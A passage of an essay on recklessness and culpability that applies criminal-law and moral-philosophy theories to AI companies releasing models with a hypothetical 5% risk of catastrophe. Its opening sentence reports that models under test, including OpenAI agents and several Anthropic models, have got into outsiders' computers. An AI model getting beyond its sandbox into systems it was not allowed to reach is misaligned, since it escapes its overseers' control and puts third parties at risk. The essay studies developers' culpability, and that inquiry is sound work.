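Few companies could be certain of that. Thieves might copy the weights, and a model under test might get into outsiders' computers, as OpenAI's agents and four of Anthropic's models have done. A company that knows this gives up control of part of the risk during training and testing. In the invented case, training, testing and internal use account for one of the five percentage points, or 50 million expected deaths. The company has to justify that part of the risk before it releases anything.

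The other four points come with release, but even then the company may give up control gradually. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can switch the model off, though it can't undo what customers have already done with it. If it publishes the weights, it can no longer switch the model off.

A company can also lose control of its decisions. Suppose it borrows billions to pay for training and can repay them only by selling the resulting model. By the time the model is ready, the managers may feel they have no choice but to sell it. According to *Redoing Criminal Law*, Alexander and Ferzan need their rule partly to deal with people who put themselves in tempting situations. Without it, someone who took a job in which he would probably end up embezzling would be culpable before taking any money. In the sequel, they argue that people can predict what others will do, but not whether they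 themselves will act on good reasons.

That may be true of a person who decides alone. But a chief executive can predict fairly well what his investors and board will want in six months, and he doesn't control them by reason and will alone. If he starts a training run expecting them to insist on release, the release is already partly outside his control. So he may become culpable for some of the four points when training begins.

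Judging each act separately also means that a company can't excuse an earlier risk by showing that its later response was justified. Suppose a company trains a dangerous model, thieves steal it, and the company's least bad option is then to give everyone else a copy so that they can defend themselves. Releasing it may be justified. But Alexander (2021) argues that acting blamelessly later has no bearing on whether someone was culpable earlier, when he created the circumstances that now excuse him. If the company had foreseen the theft, it would still have to justify training the model. Similarly, a developer that helps start a race can't use the race to justify starting it, even if the race may justify what the developer does next.

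Much of the danger after release comes from what customers may do. In *Reflections on Crime and Culpability*, Alexander and Ferzan ask when other people's possible crimes count against the person who makes them easier. A man who lights a small fire knowing that the wind may spread it has to take that risk into account. But if he knows that his companion may deliberately spread it, they are inclined not to count some of that risk against him, because otherwise his companion's willingness to do wrong would limit what he is free to do. They treat merchants as a hard case.

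Leaving the risk out seems fair to someone who sells kitchen knives, because it would be unfair to make sellers bear the burden of other people's wrongdoing. But that unfairness stays about the same while the possible harm grows. If a company believes that one of its customers may use the model to kill most people, what the company would lose by withholding it is trivial compared with that harm.

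### Sensing danger without spelling it out

People rarely assign probabilities to risks before they act. A driver who runs a red light, whom Simons calls Red, may have only a vague sense that it is dangerous. Ferzan calls this opaque recklessness, and she and Alexander count it as real recklessness. They ask what Red would have said if she had stopped for a second to think about what she meant by "dangerous". If she would have said that she might hit a pedestrian, they conclude that she was already aware of that risk in the way recklessness requires.

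Without such an extension, hardly anyone would count as reckless, because hardly anyone thinks in detail about the harm while acting. But Simons asks why the extension should cover Red and not Green, who takes his eyes off the motorway for a couple of seconds to change a CD. Green isn't thinking of danger, although he would admit at once, if asked, that he should be watching the road. He seems merely negligent, yet he too would see the risk if he thought for a second.

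Alexander and Ferzan can reply that Red consciously thought she was doing something dangerous and Green did not. Simons then changes the example so that Green feels slightly guilty, which reduces the difference between them.

A second difficulty is that the punishment Red deserves depends heavily on the hidden belief behind her unease, and there may be no fact about what that belief was. She deserves severe punishment if she believed she would probably kill someone, but hardly any if she believed she might dent a parked car.

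AI executives often speak as vaguely as Red thinks. A manager might approve a release feeling that "this could go badly". What risk she was aware of depends on how she would have explained that feeling if asked. She was aware of very little if she would have said that the model might embarrass the company, but of a possible catastrophe if she would have said that someone might use it to make a pathogen. Companies could reduce uncertainty about what managers were aware of by making them write down their worries before they approve anything.

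Even people who think in numbers may combine them wrongly or not at all. Simons imagines that Red sees a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian and a 20% chance that a pedestrian she hits will be badly hurt. The chance of a serious injury is then 2%, but someone who is bad at arithmetic might add the figures and believe that it is 30%. The invented company's 5% risk could likewise consist of a 25% chance of losing control of the system and a 20% chance that it would then kill most people. If a developer believes both figures but never multiplies them, it is hard to say that he believes there is a 5% risk, though he clearly believes there is a serious one.

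### What the sum leaves out

The formula adds up harms and benefits as if only the totals mattered. Simons doubts this and adapts an example from the legal scholar Leo Katz to show why. A driver is speeding to hospital. In one version, he has five dying passengers and can save them only by running over a pedestrian, whom he is certain to kill. In another, he has one dying passenger, and his speed creates a 20% chance of killing a pedestrian. In both versions, he saves five lives for each life he expects to take, yet knowingly killing the pedestrian seems much worse than taking the 20% risk.

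If Simons is right, knowledge isn't just a very high probability on the same scale as recklessness. This matters to the invented company, because the formula gives the same result for a 5% chance of killing five billion people as for the certain death of 250 million. Most people would be appalled by a company that knew it would kill 250 million people and went ahead because the cures would save more. The company that takes the 5% gamble hasn't knowingly killed anyone, and Simons's example suggests that it is less culpable for that reason. (Some people will think the gamble worse for a different reason, which is that it could end civilisation.)

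Intention poses a similar problem. Simons imagines that Kim and Larry both want to kill him. Larry fires at point-blank range and is almost certain to succeed. Kim likes a challenge, so she fires from across the room with a single bullet and gives herself only a 30% chance. By the formula, Kim imposes less than a third of the risk that Larry does, but she doesn't seem much less culpable.

Alexander and Ferzan can say that Kim's reason is so bad that it makes up most of the difference. But then they have to explain how bad each reason is, which will require most of what lawyers already say about intention. Reasons also differ in kind, from the wicked to the merely trivial. Alexander and Ferzan accept that legislators would need to set weights for different interests and reasons. Simons suspects that distinct offences, such as attempted murder and the reckless firing of a gun, would soon return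 under other names, leaving little simplification.

In their first book, the authors already recognise that it may matter who bears a risk. Building a tunnel may be justified even though a few workers will probably die. They ask whether it would still be justified if the builders knew the noise would kill Sam, who lives nearby and can't be moved because he has a rare illness. The expected number of deaths could be the same in both cases. With the invented company, most people would die at once if things went wrong. The victims would not be picked out in advance like Sam, nor would they be a few unlucky people among many who benefit.

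*Redoing Criminal Law* describes a case from the sequel in which a large man named Alex has fallen asleep on trolley tracks. His body would stop a runaway trolley before it reached five trapped workers. Betty can wake him but can't free the workers. Letting him sleep would save more lives, but Alexander and Ferzan mostly conclude that she may wake him, because she doesn't have to let his body be used to save the others.

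That seems the right answer, but it doesn't follow from the formula alone. Somebody has to decide what people may do to one another before deciding which risks and benefits count. A company that imposes a 5% risk could therefore be culpable even if the benefits outweigh the risk, because it may have no right to make other people bear it.

Simons also asks what the phrase "insufficient concern" adds. Usually it is just a label for an act whose reasons don't justify its risks, as in Darla's case. But Alexander and Ferzan sometimes treat concern as varying even when the risks and reasons stay the same. They say that a person who takes a risk after more time to reflect shows less concern than one who decided in a hurry. In their 2018 summary of the theory, they also count how long a culpable act lasts.

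These additions are sensible, though they mean that risks and reasons aren't enough to determine culpability. They also strengthen the case against AI developers. A driver approaching the parked van has a second or two to decide, but a company plans a training run for months, can commission studies and ask outsiders for advice, and then keeps the run going for weeks. If its reasons are inadequate, it can't claim that it had no time to think.

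### People who think they care enough

Walen objects most strongly to how Alexander and Ferzan treat two kinds of mistake differently. They excuse people who fail to notice a risk because nobody can choose to notice what he hasn't noticed. But a selfish person who sincerely believes that she gives others all the concern they are due can't choose to drop that belief at the moment of acting either. Walen argues that if inability excuses the person who forgets the child in the bath, it should excuse her too, and then hardly anybody is culpable.

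Walen rejects the reply that selfish people know, deep down, that they are selfish. People who are tempted to be cruel and feel bad about it may know, but someone who has thought about her values and embraced them will think her critics are sanctimonious fools. He quotes a footnote in which Alexander and Ferzan admit that they can only assert their belief that mistakes about justification are culpable and mistakes about facts are not. He would rather blame people for both kinds of mistake, which means accepting that negligence can be culpable.

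*Redoing Criminal Law* suggests that the sequel has a chapter on moral ignorance partly because it is hard to know what to say about a person who is unsure whether his act is wrong. Plain ignorance is less of a problem for Alexander and Ferzan, since their system would punish only acts that everyone can be trusted to know are wrong. Somebody who doesn't know that murder is wrong is either worse for not knowing or so disordered that the criminal law shouldn't apply to him.

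That deals with murderers better than with AI developers. Everyone knows that it is wrong to kill most people, but it isn't common knowledge whether a 50% chance of curing disease justifies a 5% chance of killing them. Suppose that two developers build the same system and expose the same people to it, but one underestimates the danger and the other overestimates how much danger the benefits can justify. On Alexander and Ferzan's account, the first may be innocent while the second is culpable, and outsiders who saw only what the developers did could not tell which was which.

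## Is recklessness a failure to care about others?

Alexander and Ferzan judge how much a person cares by the risks she takes and her reasons for taking them, so they can say that Darla showed too little concern for a friend she was fond of. Other philosophers start from resentment. If a driver breaks your leg, you will probably want to know whether he meant to do it, whether he saw you, and whether seeing you would have made any difference to him.

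The English philosopher P. F. Strawson made questions like these central to his account of blame in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). In a passage that Ayars (2021) quotes in *Blaming for Unreasonableness*, Strawson claims that resentment and similar emotions rest on a demand that other people show us some good will, or at least no ill will or "indifferent disregard". This demand explains why many excuses work. If the driver's brakes failed without warning, the woman's leg hurts just as much, but she has no reason to think her safety didn't matter to him.

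If Strawson is right, a reckless person who wishes nobody harm is to blame for indifference. But the driver who speeds past the parked van may be anxious about anyone who might be behind it, in which case it isn't obvious in what sense he is indifferent.

### Character, judgment and regard

Philosophers who accept Strawson's idea disagree about what a person's "will" is. In *Qualities of Will*, Shoemaker (2014) sorts their answers into three kinds: the person's character, the person's judgment about what they have reason to do, and the person's regard for others.

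If the will is character, blame depends on what kind of man the driver is. If he has driven considerately for thirty years, his dash past the van tells us little about his character, so we would have little to blame him for. That seems too lenient. In *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*, Simons (2014) points out that when a paragon of virtue loses his temper and kills someone, his spotless record has no obvious bearing on the punishment he deserves. Similarly, an AI executive's years of kindness wouldn't have much bearing on whether a particular launch was reckless.

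If the will is judgment, the driver's regard for others depends on what he counted as a reason. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, one of Shoemaker's examples, thinks that a person's attitude to others consists in the reasons he acts on and the considerations he doesn't count against acting. The driver gave a few minutes of lunch more weight than a stranger's safety, so his judgment was bad even if he felt anxious. The case is harder to assess if he correctly judged that he ought to slow down but didn't.

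If the will in question is regard, the driver has to take seriously the position of the people he endangers, not just know what they would feel. Shoemaker observes that a psychopath may take a keen interest in what causes other people pain, but only so that he can cause it. A driver with plenty of regard can still judge badly, for instance by overestimating how quickly he can brake.

Shoemaker thinks that none of these readings explains all our reactions, partly because we are so ambivalent about people with psychopathy, clinical depression or dementia. He would keep all three and match each with different emotions. Roughly, we admire people for their character, feel pride or regret about our own judgments, and get angry when others show us too little regard. So somebody could admire an AI executive's character and still be angry about how little regard he showed for the people he endangered.

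### Caring and what moves a person

Arpaly, in *Quality of Will and (Some) Unusual Behavior*, describes good will as caring about the things a moral person cares about, such as whether people suffer. On her theory, a wrong act is blameworthy only if it comes from ill will or from moral indifference, her term for a shortage of good will. A person has ill will if what counts against an act attracts him to it, as when he does something because it will hurt someone. Someone who kills for money may have no ill will. He would have been just as happy to get the money without killing, but he doesn't care enough about his victim's life.

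Caring, in this sense, depends on what moves a person to act. In an earlier book that Ayars quotes, Arpaly describes moral concern as an intrinsic desire to follow what is in fact morality. A person can't acquire this desire just by believing his cause is good.

Indifference is often hard to tell from something more innocent. Arpaly imagines a historian, Amina, who forgets to answer an email from a colleague, Ophelia. Ophelia is furious and says that Amina would have remembered if the email had come from someone famous. The department's administrator defends Amina, who also forgets emails about her own tenure case and loses cheques made out to her. Most people look after their own interests, so someone who is just as forgetful about theirs is probably absent-minded rather than indifferent.

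This test also works quite well for companies. If a developer tests exhaustively for faults that would lose it customers but hardly at all for faults that would hurt outsiders, absent-mindedness is a poor explanation for the difference. Arpaly warns that the test fails for people who don't care much about their own interests, and some founders may be such people.

The driver who sees the van understands that somebody may get hurt, and this moves him less than it would move a person of good will. He is therefore morally indifferent to some degree, even though he would be delighted if everyone got home safely. Arpaly's cats, by contrast, can't be indifferent in her sense to whether they damage her computer, because they have no concept of a computer. The driver with the bleeding passenger needn't be indifferent at all, because someone who cared properly about everybody involved might drive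 just as fast.

So Arpaly's theory can't replace weighing risks and reasons. Whether a danger moved the driver enough depends on how much it should have moved him, and that depends on how good his reasons were for keeping up his speed.

### Failing to notice

Duff argues in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* that failing to notice something can itself show indifference. He gives the example of a bridegroom who misses his wedding because he forgot about it while in the pub with his friends. In Duff's view, the man couldn't have forgotten if he had cared about his bride at all.

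Duff thinks people are reckless when their actions display "practical indifference" to others, whatever they are feeling. He applies the idea to a Scottish robber called Miller, who hit his victim on the head with a piece of wood so hard that the man died. Even if it never crossed Miller's mind that the blow might kill, Duff would call him reckless, because he could hardly have missed such an obvious danger unless he didn't care about the man's life.

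People can also overlook a risk for reasons other than indifference. A sailor named Faulkner went into his ship's spirit room to steal rum, lit a match to see what he was doing, and destroyed the ship. Duff thinks he was grossly negligent but not reckless. Faulkner was absorbed in his theft, and the fire endangered his own life too, which suggests he wasn't indifferent to the risk.

Duff also doubts that everyone who knowingly takes a risk is equally indifferent. He imagines a man throwing debris off a roof, aware that somebody could be passing below but thinking it unlikely. He calls this conscious negligence, and says it doesn't show utter disregard for other people's safety. This example is a weak defence for a developer who thinks catastrophe unlikely, if the risk is 5% and falls on most of humanity. We would expect the man on the roof to stop and look over the edge if he thought there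 was a one-in-twenty chance of killing everybody in the street.

Greenberg, in *Awareness and the Recklessness/Negligence Distinction*, defends the usual view that recklessness requires awareness. He focuses on the later, 2019 version of Duff's theory, in which a reckless person endorses a risk as worth taking for the sake of what he is doing. Greenberg argues that endorsing a risk is a way of responding to it, and that nobody can respond to a fact he is unaware of. A man who stops hammering because the doorbell rings hasn't responded to the danger of smashing through his neighbour's wall, even though stopping was the right thing to do about it.

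Greenberg accepts that failing to notice something can show a lack of care about that kind of thing. A man who tells an embarrassing story about his partner, and doesn't see that she is uncomfortable, may not care much about her discomfort in general. But he hasn't decided that telling the story is worth making her uncomfortable tonight.

Greenberg argues that awareness matters because it gives a person an extra chance to respond well. A person can be aware in his sense without having a conscious thought, as when a driver changes gear before a roundabout without telling herself that she needs to. He compares a man who knows he might break a window but shows off a martial arts move beside it anyway, and breaks it, with a woman who cuts down a tree without noticing that it will smash her neighbour's window. Both could have avoided the damage, but she would have had to notice the danger first,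 while he only had to act on what he already knew. Greenberg therefore considers the man more to blame, other things being equal.

That seems right, and it explains why reluctance is a poor defence. Greenberg mentions a building foreman who knows his site is unsafe and unhappily carries on because he has to finish the job on time. The foreman could have protected his workers and didn't. But much of Duff's view still holds. Ignoring a known danger can be worse than missing the same danger, even if the person who missed it also cared too little. A developer who has never thought about the dangers may not be reckless in Greenberg's sense but may still be indifferent to the people he puts at risk.

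### Knowing more and caring more

Other things often aren't equal. Simons compares two manufacturers. One carefully studies the dangers of a design and wrongly concludes that the benefits slightly outweigh them. The other does no research because it is in a hurry to start selling. The careful manufacturer is less culpable, even though it knows more about the danger when it starts selling.

Simons therefore thinks that the usual ranking of states of mind depends too heavily on beliefs. Suppose a torturer who enjoys hurting his victim wants to keep him alive as long as possible, but the victim dies. The torturer neither intended the death nor was practically certain of it, so under a simple ranking he is merely reckless. Yet he seems as culpable as many deliberate killers. American courts can often convict such people of murder under a separate rule for killings that show extreme indifference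 to life. That rule can also cover someone who, like Darla, plays Russian roulette with another person.

A person can also know that he will do harm without being to blame for it. Simons gives the example of someone who will drive 700,000 miles in his lifetime and can predict that he will damage somebody's property in at least one accident that isn't his fault. He also describes an experiment in which Francis Shen and colleagues asked ordinary people to sort scenarios into the *Model Penal Code*'s categories. Participants could reliably tell reckless conduct from negligent conduct, but not from knowing conduct. Perhaps they don't see why a higher probability of harm should make so much difference to blame.

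Simons considers keeping the existing categories and adding "culpable indifference". For AI developers, this means that comparing their estimates of the risk isn't enough to judge how much they care about others. A company that estimates the risk at 5% after a year of research may care more about outsiders than one that says 1% without having investigated it.

### How much disregard does an act show?

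People sometimes care less about others than their conduct suggests. *Who Cares What You Think?* (Sarch 2017) imagines Jack and Jill, who each use software to skim a total of $500 from other people's bank accounts, a fraction of a cent at a time. Jack thinks of it as a harmless prank. Jill hates the people in her community and would gladly kill them, but she is ill and far away, and this is the most harm she can do at present. If a court measured culpability by all the malice behind an act, it would have to treat Jill's small theft as an extremely serious crime.

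Sarch proposes that an act is criminally culpable only to the extent of the disregard it manifests. He measures this by the smallest error in weighing reasons that could have led an otherwise decent person to do the same thing, given what the actual person believed. Suppose the reasons for speeding past the van deserve a weight of 2 and the reasons against deserve 12. A decent person would slow down. To get her to speed, we would have to change her weights by slightly more than 10 in total, by raising the 2, lowering the 12 or both. So the driver's act manifests slightly more than 10 units of disregard.

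Now suppose he hates pedestrians, and actually gives the reasons for speeding a weight of 30 and the reasons against a weight of 1. His real error is 39, but Sarch would still hold him criminally culpable only for the 10 or so. Sarch thinks the state should give the people it accuses the benefit of the doubt because it is much more powerful than they are.

Walen objects that Sarch's theory is too objective to be a theory of culpability. He thinks it measures how wrong the act was, since it largely ignores the actual quality of the person's will. Sarch replies that a person is culpable on his theory only if she actually gave the reasons against the act too little weight and acted partly because of that. The theory also never attributes more disregard to her than she has. Even a thief who agonises and only just brings herself to steal must have misjudged the reasons by at least the minimum,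 or she wouldn't have stolen.

The reply is good enough for a criminal court. But Sarch's method provides only a minimum, and people who blame one another outside court needn't limit themselves to it. If Jill's victims knew what she wanted to do to them, they would be right to think much worse of her than of Jack.

Sarch has also extended the theory to people who act under pressure. A scientist who steals enriched uranium because a gang threatens to hurt her daughter may do wrong without being culpable, because a person of reasonable firmness would have done the same. If the gang only threatens to smash the windows of a man's convertible, he should refuse. A developer who blames pressure from rivals is probably closer to the man with the convertible, at least if the developer stands to lose only market share.

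### A founder who loves humanity

Suppose the founder of the invented company says he loves humanity, and means it. The thought of children with cancer makes him cry. Suppose also that he knows about the 5% risk and goes ahead, and that the benefits don't justify the risk.

His love counts for something if we are judging his character, but otherwise it doesn't help him much. Duff would judge him by what he did, as the bride would if her bridegroom swore that he adored her. Arpaly would ask whether his love moves him when he is the one creating the danger. He may care a great deal about other people's illnesses but much less about the possibility of killing them, in which case his good will is real but uneven.

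Sarch compares two men who act without justification. One callously takes a 30% chance of killing somebody, and the other is full of regret but does something he knows will kill. Sarch thinks the regretful man is more culpable, because it would take a bigger error to get a decent person to kill knowingly than to take the 30% risk. By the same reasoning, the founder's tenderness doesn't make his decision less culpable.

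A founder's precautions are evidence of what he cares about, but they also change what he does. It takes less disregard to release a system after months of testing than to release it untested. But precautions can't make up for a bad reason for taking the risk. The defendant in *Shimmen*, a martial arts expert, kicked toward a shop window to impress his friends, aiming to miss it by two inches instead of two millimetres. Duff still considers him reckless, since showing off doesn't justify even a slight risk to someone else's property. A precaution is better evidence of regard if it means giving up something the founder badly wants, such as being first, than if he would have taken it anyway to protect his business.

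The value of candour depends on what people can do with it. If the man on the roof shouts a warning, the people below can step aside. Most people can't step aside from an AI catastrophe, so the founder's warnings help them only if someone else, perhaps a government, can act on them. If he warns the public but resists every law that his warnings seem to call for, he shows that he knows about the danger but shows little regard for the people it threatens.

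Sacrifice is harder to interpret. A founder who gives away his shares probably isn't building AI for the money. But people will also give up a great deal for glory or to prove they were right, and neither motive involves caring about anybody else.

All of this is evidence of how much the founder cares, and some of it may be good evidence. But however generous he may have been the week before, he is to blame for giving other people too little weight when he chose to go ahead.

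### Blame without indifference

Some people seem to deserve blame even though they cared as much as they should. In *Two Dimensions of Responsibility*, Madigan (2023) argues that we also hold people responsible for how skilfully they carry out what they intend, a skill Madigan calls competence of will. Seven astronauts died when the shuttle *Challenger* exploded because seals in its rocket boosters failed after an unusually cold night. An engineer who had miscalculated how the seals would behave in the cold might well blame herself, even if she cared deeply about the crew. Madigan supposes instead that the shuttle had carried only robots on a purely scientific mission. It would still make sense for the engineer to blame herself, although nobody's life was at stake.

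Madigan separates skill from luck by imagining an American football player whose terrible kick is heading wide until a hawk catches the ball and drops it between the posts. The fans may be ecstatic, but they have no reason to praise the kicker.

One could reply that booing a footballer isn't the same as resenting him. That reply is less convincing for the engineer with a crew to protect, because people who take charge of others' lives owe them competence as well as good intentions. If an AI company's safety team botches a test, outsiders may reasonably blame the team, however much its members care. That doesn't make the company reckless, unless somebody there suspected that the team wasn't competent enough to do the job.

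Ayars argues that people can be to blame for bad reasoning too. Her example is Marie, an experienced engineer who has to decide whether to close a bridge while she tests it with heavy weights. The evidence clearly shows that she should. But it is a sunny day, which makes a disaster harder to imagine, and she concludes that the risk isn't significant. The bridge collapses and kills a pedestrian. Marie always closes a bridge when she thinks a test is too risky, and she wasn't trying to save herself trouble. Ayars thinks she is still to blame, because she was perfectly able to draw the right conclusion and failed to.

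Ayars argues that Marie's failure to check her reasoning doesn't show that she cared too little, because the decision was properly hers to make and she could have checked it several times and made the same mistake each time. If Ayars is right, a lack of good will can't explain all blame. It may still explain recklessness, because Marie didn't knowingly take a significant risk and so was negligent rather than reckless.

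A developer can have both faults at once. Suppose the invented company's evidence pointed to a 20% risk, but its staff settled on 5% because recent models had behaved well and a disaster was hard to picture. If the benefits don't justify even a 5% risk, the company is reckless about the danger it saw. It may also be to blame for the fifteen percentage points of risk it missed, as Marie was for the bridge, however much its staff cared about the people they put at risk.

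## Does sincerely believing that the benefits outweigh the risks defeat the charge?

A company that underestimates a danger can't consciously disregard the part it missed, so its sincerity matters. But developers usually defend themselves by appealing to a broader belief, that what they are building is worth the risk. This belief combines judgments about how likely the harm is, how likely and how large the benefits are, and how to weigh them against each other. The law treats a mistake about the weighing differently from a mistake about the harm or the benefits.

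Three versions of the invented company are each about to build the same system. The evidence supports the usual 5% chance of catastrophe, or 250 million expected deaths. It also supports a 50% chance of preventing 25 million deaths a year for ten years, or 125 million expected lives saved. On these figures, nobody should build the system.

The complacent company thinks the chance of catastrophe is only 0.01%, because its last few models did no serious harm. It therefore expects to lose half a million lives and save 125 million. The optimistic company accepts the 5% but has persuaded itself that the system will prevent deaths for forty years, which would raise the expected gain to 500 million lives. The bold company has all its facts right and knows that going ahead will, on average, lose two lives for every one it saves, but thinks technological progress is worth the loss.

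All three would pass a lie detector test if they said that the benefits outweigh the risks.

### The rifle that should have been empty

Early on New Year's Day 1985, a man who had been drinking all evening shot Gordon Ulrich above the left knee after an argument about the shooter's girlfriend. Witnesses said he had threatened to blow Ulrich's brains out. The shooter testified that he thought his rifle was unloaded because he always kept one round in the chamber and two in the clip, and he had worked the action three times to eject them. But he hadn't looked in the chamber. If he had put all three rounds in the clip when he cleaned the rifle the day before, working the action three times would have left the last round in the chamber, ready to fire.

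*People v. Rypinski* (1990) concerned a man who said he had thought his rifle was empty. The jury acquitted him of intentional assault but convicted him of reckless assault. The trial judge had told jurors that a mistake of fact could be a defence to the intentional charges, but refused to say the same about recklessness. Five judges of the New York Appellate Division unanimously reversed the conviction. Recklessness in New York requires awareness of a risk, and a man who sincerely believes his rifle is empty isn't aware that it may go off.

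The judgment is narrower than it may sound. The judges didn't decide that the man was telling the truth, and they allowed prosecutors to take new charges to another grand jury. They noted that New York, like the *Model Penal Code*, doesn't require a mistake to be reasonable, but the official commentary they cited for this concerns intentional and knowing crimes. The same court went further in *People v. Grinage* (2000), where a man accused of depraved indifference murder said he had thought his handgun was unloaded. The prosecution argued that such a mistake had to be reasonable. The court said it did not, even for reckless conduct, and acknowledged that two other New York decisions had gone the other way.

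On this approach, a court should judge the complacent company by its own 0.01% estimate, even though it has poor grounds for it. By its own figures, the company expects to save 250 lives for each one it loses, so it isn't reckless. At most, it is negligent about the danger it failed to see.

The company has to believe the figure, though, and a person's real estimate of a risk includes any doubts about the figure they state. Suppose the company's managers say 0.01% but privately think there is an even chance that their critics are right about the 5%. Then they really believe the risk is about 2.5%, at which the expected deaths equal the expected lives saved. Similarly, if the man with the rifle thought a round might still be in it, he was aware of a risk, however much he hoped it was empty. If the grounds for a belief are very poor, a jury may also wonder whether anyone held it.

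A company may be morally to blame even where the law would excuse it. Albuquerque (2024), in *Recklessness and Responsibility*, argues that the relevant risk is the one a reasonable person would see in the evidence available to the agent, whatever the agent's own estimate. To be blameworthy for an outcome, the agent must believe at the time that her action is risky in a general way, and she must be disposed to believe in the specific risk, given what else she believes and perceives. The complacent company knows that its work carries some danger. On this view, it might be to blame for the catastrophe if its staff would reach a much higher estimate of the risk as soon as they thought through its own test results, but it isn't to blame if nothing it knows points to a higher risk.

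### Overrated benefits and private scales

The optimistic company's mistake is also about facts, and there is a good case for treating it in the same way. Suppose a driver speeds past the parked van because his passenger has collapsed and he thinks she is having a heart attack. In fact she has fainted. He has misjudged the benefit of speeding, not the danger, and few people would call him reckless. He would also pass Alexander and Ferzan's test, which uses his own estimates. (Whether the act itself is justified when he is wrong about the facts is a separate question.)

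The English test refers to circumstances "known" to the defendant, which is awkward here because nobody can know that a passenger is having a heart attack if she isn't. A court that read the word strictly would have to ignore what the driver was trying to do. It would be fairer to let him rely on what he honestly believed. The optimistic company could then rely on its forty years, provided it had discounted them for the possibility that its scientists were wrong. Forecasts about future medicine should be discounted heavily, and if the company never discounted its own, it is doubtful whether it believed in the forty years or only hoped for them.

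The bold company doesn't get this help, because it has judged the danger and the benefits accurately. The remaining question is whether the benefits justify the danger, and both the *Model Penal Code* and the English test leave that to the court. If the law used each defendant's own values, the people who cared least about others would be the hardest to convict, since they would think almost any risk worth taking.

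Albuquerque agrees that a person can be morally blameworthy for taking an unjustified risk without believing it is unjustified. So the bold company's sincerity doesn't clear it. An American court would overlook a small mistake in weighing, because the law requires a gross deviation, but giving up two lives to save one isn't a small mistake.

### People who see too much danger

*Rypinski* protects people who see less danger than they should. The legal scholar Findlay Stark considers people who see more danger than they should, and argues that someone should normally count as reckless only if it was reasonable for her to believe that she was putting others at risk.

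In one example, a law professor wants to take his children to a conference in Tel Aviv. Television reports show what looks like a war zone, but he is so keen to attend that he takes them anyway. When they arrive, he learns that all the violence is in Ramallah and his children were never in danger. In another example, from Sarch, a woman named Falecia calls a film studio and jokingly threatens to drug everyone there to death. She realises that she may cause a panic, but she sounds so much like the cartoon canary Tweety Bird that anybody who answered would think she was offering to hug them. If recklessness depends only on what people believe, both the professor and Falecia are reckless.

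The law could avoid this result by convicting people only if they put somebody in actual danger, but Stark thinks that would give too much weight to luck. He discusses Parker, a lodger who set fire to a sofa hoping that the council would rehouse the tenant he lived with. The neighbours on the other side of the wall happened to be out. If Parker thought they might be in, he was just as culpable as someone who did the same thing when they were in.

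Alexander and Ferzan would say there is no true risk to compare a person's belief with, because once all the facts are known, the harm either happens or it doesn't. Stark replies that evidence can support a probability too. Anyone with Parker's evidence would have thought the neighbours might be in danger. Stark would acquit a person only if nobody with ordinary intelligence and a basic knowledge of the world would have believed in the danger, a test adapted from one Duff devised for hopeless attempts at crime. This test may clear Falecia. The professor's case is harder because it depends partly on how much people can be expected to know about the geography of Israel.

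Stark's requirement can only help defendants. It doesn't make the complacent company reckless for being unreasonably confident, because Stark thinks anyone who unreasonably underestimates a risk is at most negligent about it.

He makes an exception for people who overestimate a risk that would be unjustified even at its true size. Carrie drives past a school at 50 miles per hour in a 30 zone, thinking it is break time and that she may well kill a child. The children are obviously in class. She is still reckless if a reasonable person would have seen a smaller but unjustifiable risk of killing somebody. But if Sally is terrified of driving, keeps to the speed limit and hits a man who darts out of an alley, she probably isn't reckless, even though she thought she was doing something very dangerous.

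Suppose the bold company believes the risk is 5%, but the evidence supports only 3%. The expected deaths, at 150 million, still exceed the 125 million lives saved, so the company is reckless about the 3% risk. If the evidence supports only 1%, the expected deaths fall to 50 million, and Stark would not consider the company reckless.

Under Stark's test, a company that had warned about extinction could argue in court that no sensible person would have believed the warning. This defence would probably fail, because the test rules out only very foolish beliefs, and many experienced researchers share this one. It would also do little for the company's moral reputation. If its managers were prepared to gamble with what they took to be a 5% chance of killing most people, they showed the same disregard even if their fear was unfounded. Stark concedes that his rule gives up a little justice in such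 cases, but he thinks it is worth it to stop the state from prying into harmless conduct in search of guilty beliefs.

### Can a mistake about morality excuse?

The bold company may have one more defence, which is that it thought as carefully as anyone could about how to weigh lives against progress, even if it reached the wrong answer. It then seems morally no different from someone who makes an innocent mistake of fact. Mason (2015) imagines pulling a lever without knowing, or having any way to know, that it operates a device for killing puppies. Nobody would blame you for that, and some philosophers think blameless moral ignorance should excuse people in the same way.

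Alvarez and Littlejohn (2017) set out Michael Zimmerman's argument for this view in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*. In the argument, Agnes does something wrong without believing that it is wrong. Zimmerman claims that she is culpable for it only if she is culpable for her ignorance, and that she can be culpable only for what she controls. But people can't directly control what they are ignorant of, so she is culpable for her ignorance only if she is culpable for something she did earlier that led to it, such as refusing to look into the matter. If she didn't believe that was wrong either, the same argument applies again. On Zimmerman's argument, then, she is blameless unless her ignorance can be traced back to something she did while believing it was wrong.

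Gideon Rosen reaches much the same conclusion. *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen 1999) starts by distinguishing acting wrongly from being to blame, using the example of a kleptomaniac who steals a sweet. Rosen later argued that it is unfair to blame a person who blamelessly believes there is no compelling moral reason against what he is doing. On this view, blame always traces back to someone doing something while fully aware that they ought not to, which philosophers call clear-eyed akrasia.

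On this view, the bold company's founder could be blameless if he never acted against his own conscience. It would be different if he had once thought he ought to ask outsiders whether his plan was acceptable, and had put it off because he feared their answer.

Elizabeth Harman disagrees. In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011), she accepts that Anne may be blameless if she spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee thinking it is sugar. But she argues that we have a moral obligation to believe the moral truths that bear on what we are doing, and that we are often to blame for not believing them, even if we made no mistake in how we managed our beliefs. If Anne knew it was cyanide and sincerely thought there was nothing wrong with poisoning Bill, she would be to blame for that belief as well as for the poisoning.

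Arpaly's account of good will supports the same conclusion, since it doesn't require people to think of what they care about as moral. Alvarez and Littlejohn agree with her and Harman. They imagine an employer, Ayn, who knows exactly how much her demands harm her workers. Their suffering doesn't move her, and she sees nothing wrong in making the demands. They argue that it would be strange if respecting morality's authority mattered more, morally, than caring about the people she is morally required to protect.

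They also offer a counterexample to Zimmerman. You have listed ten things to do today, and you believe you ought to do them all. Your guardian angel tells you that one of them is wrong and offers to tell you which. You stop believing that you ought to do any particular thing on the list, but you decline the offer and do all ten. You seem to be to blame, although you never did anything you believed at the time to be wrong.

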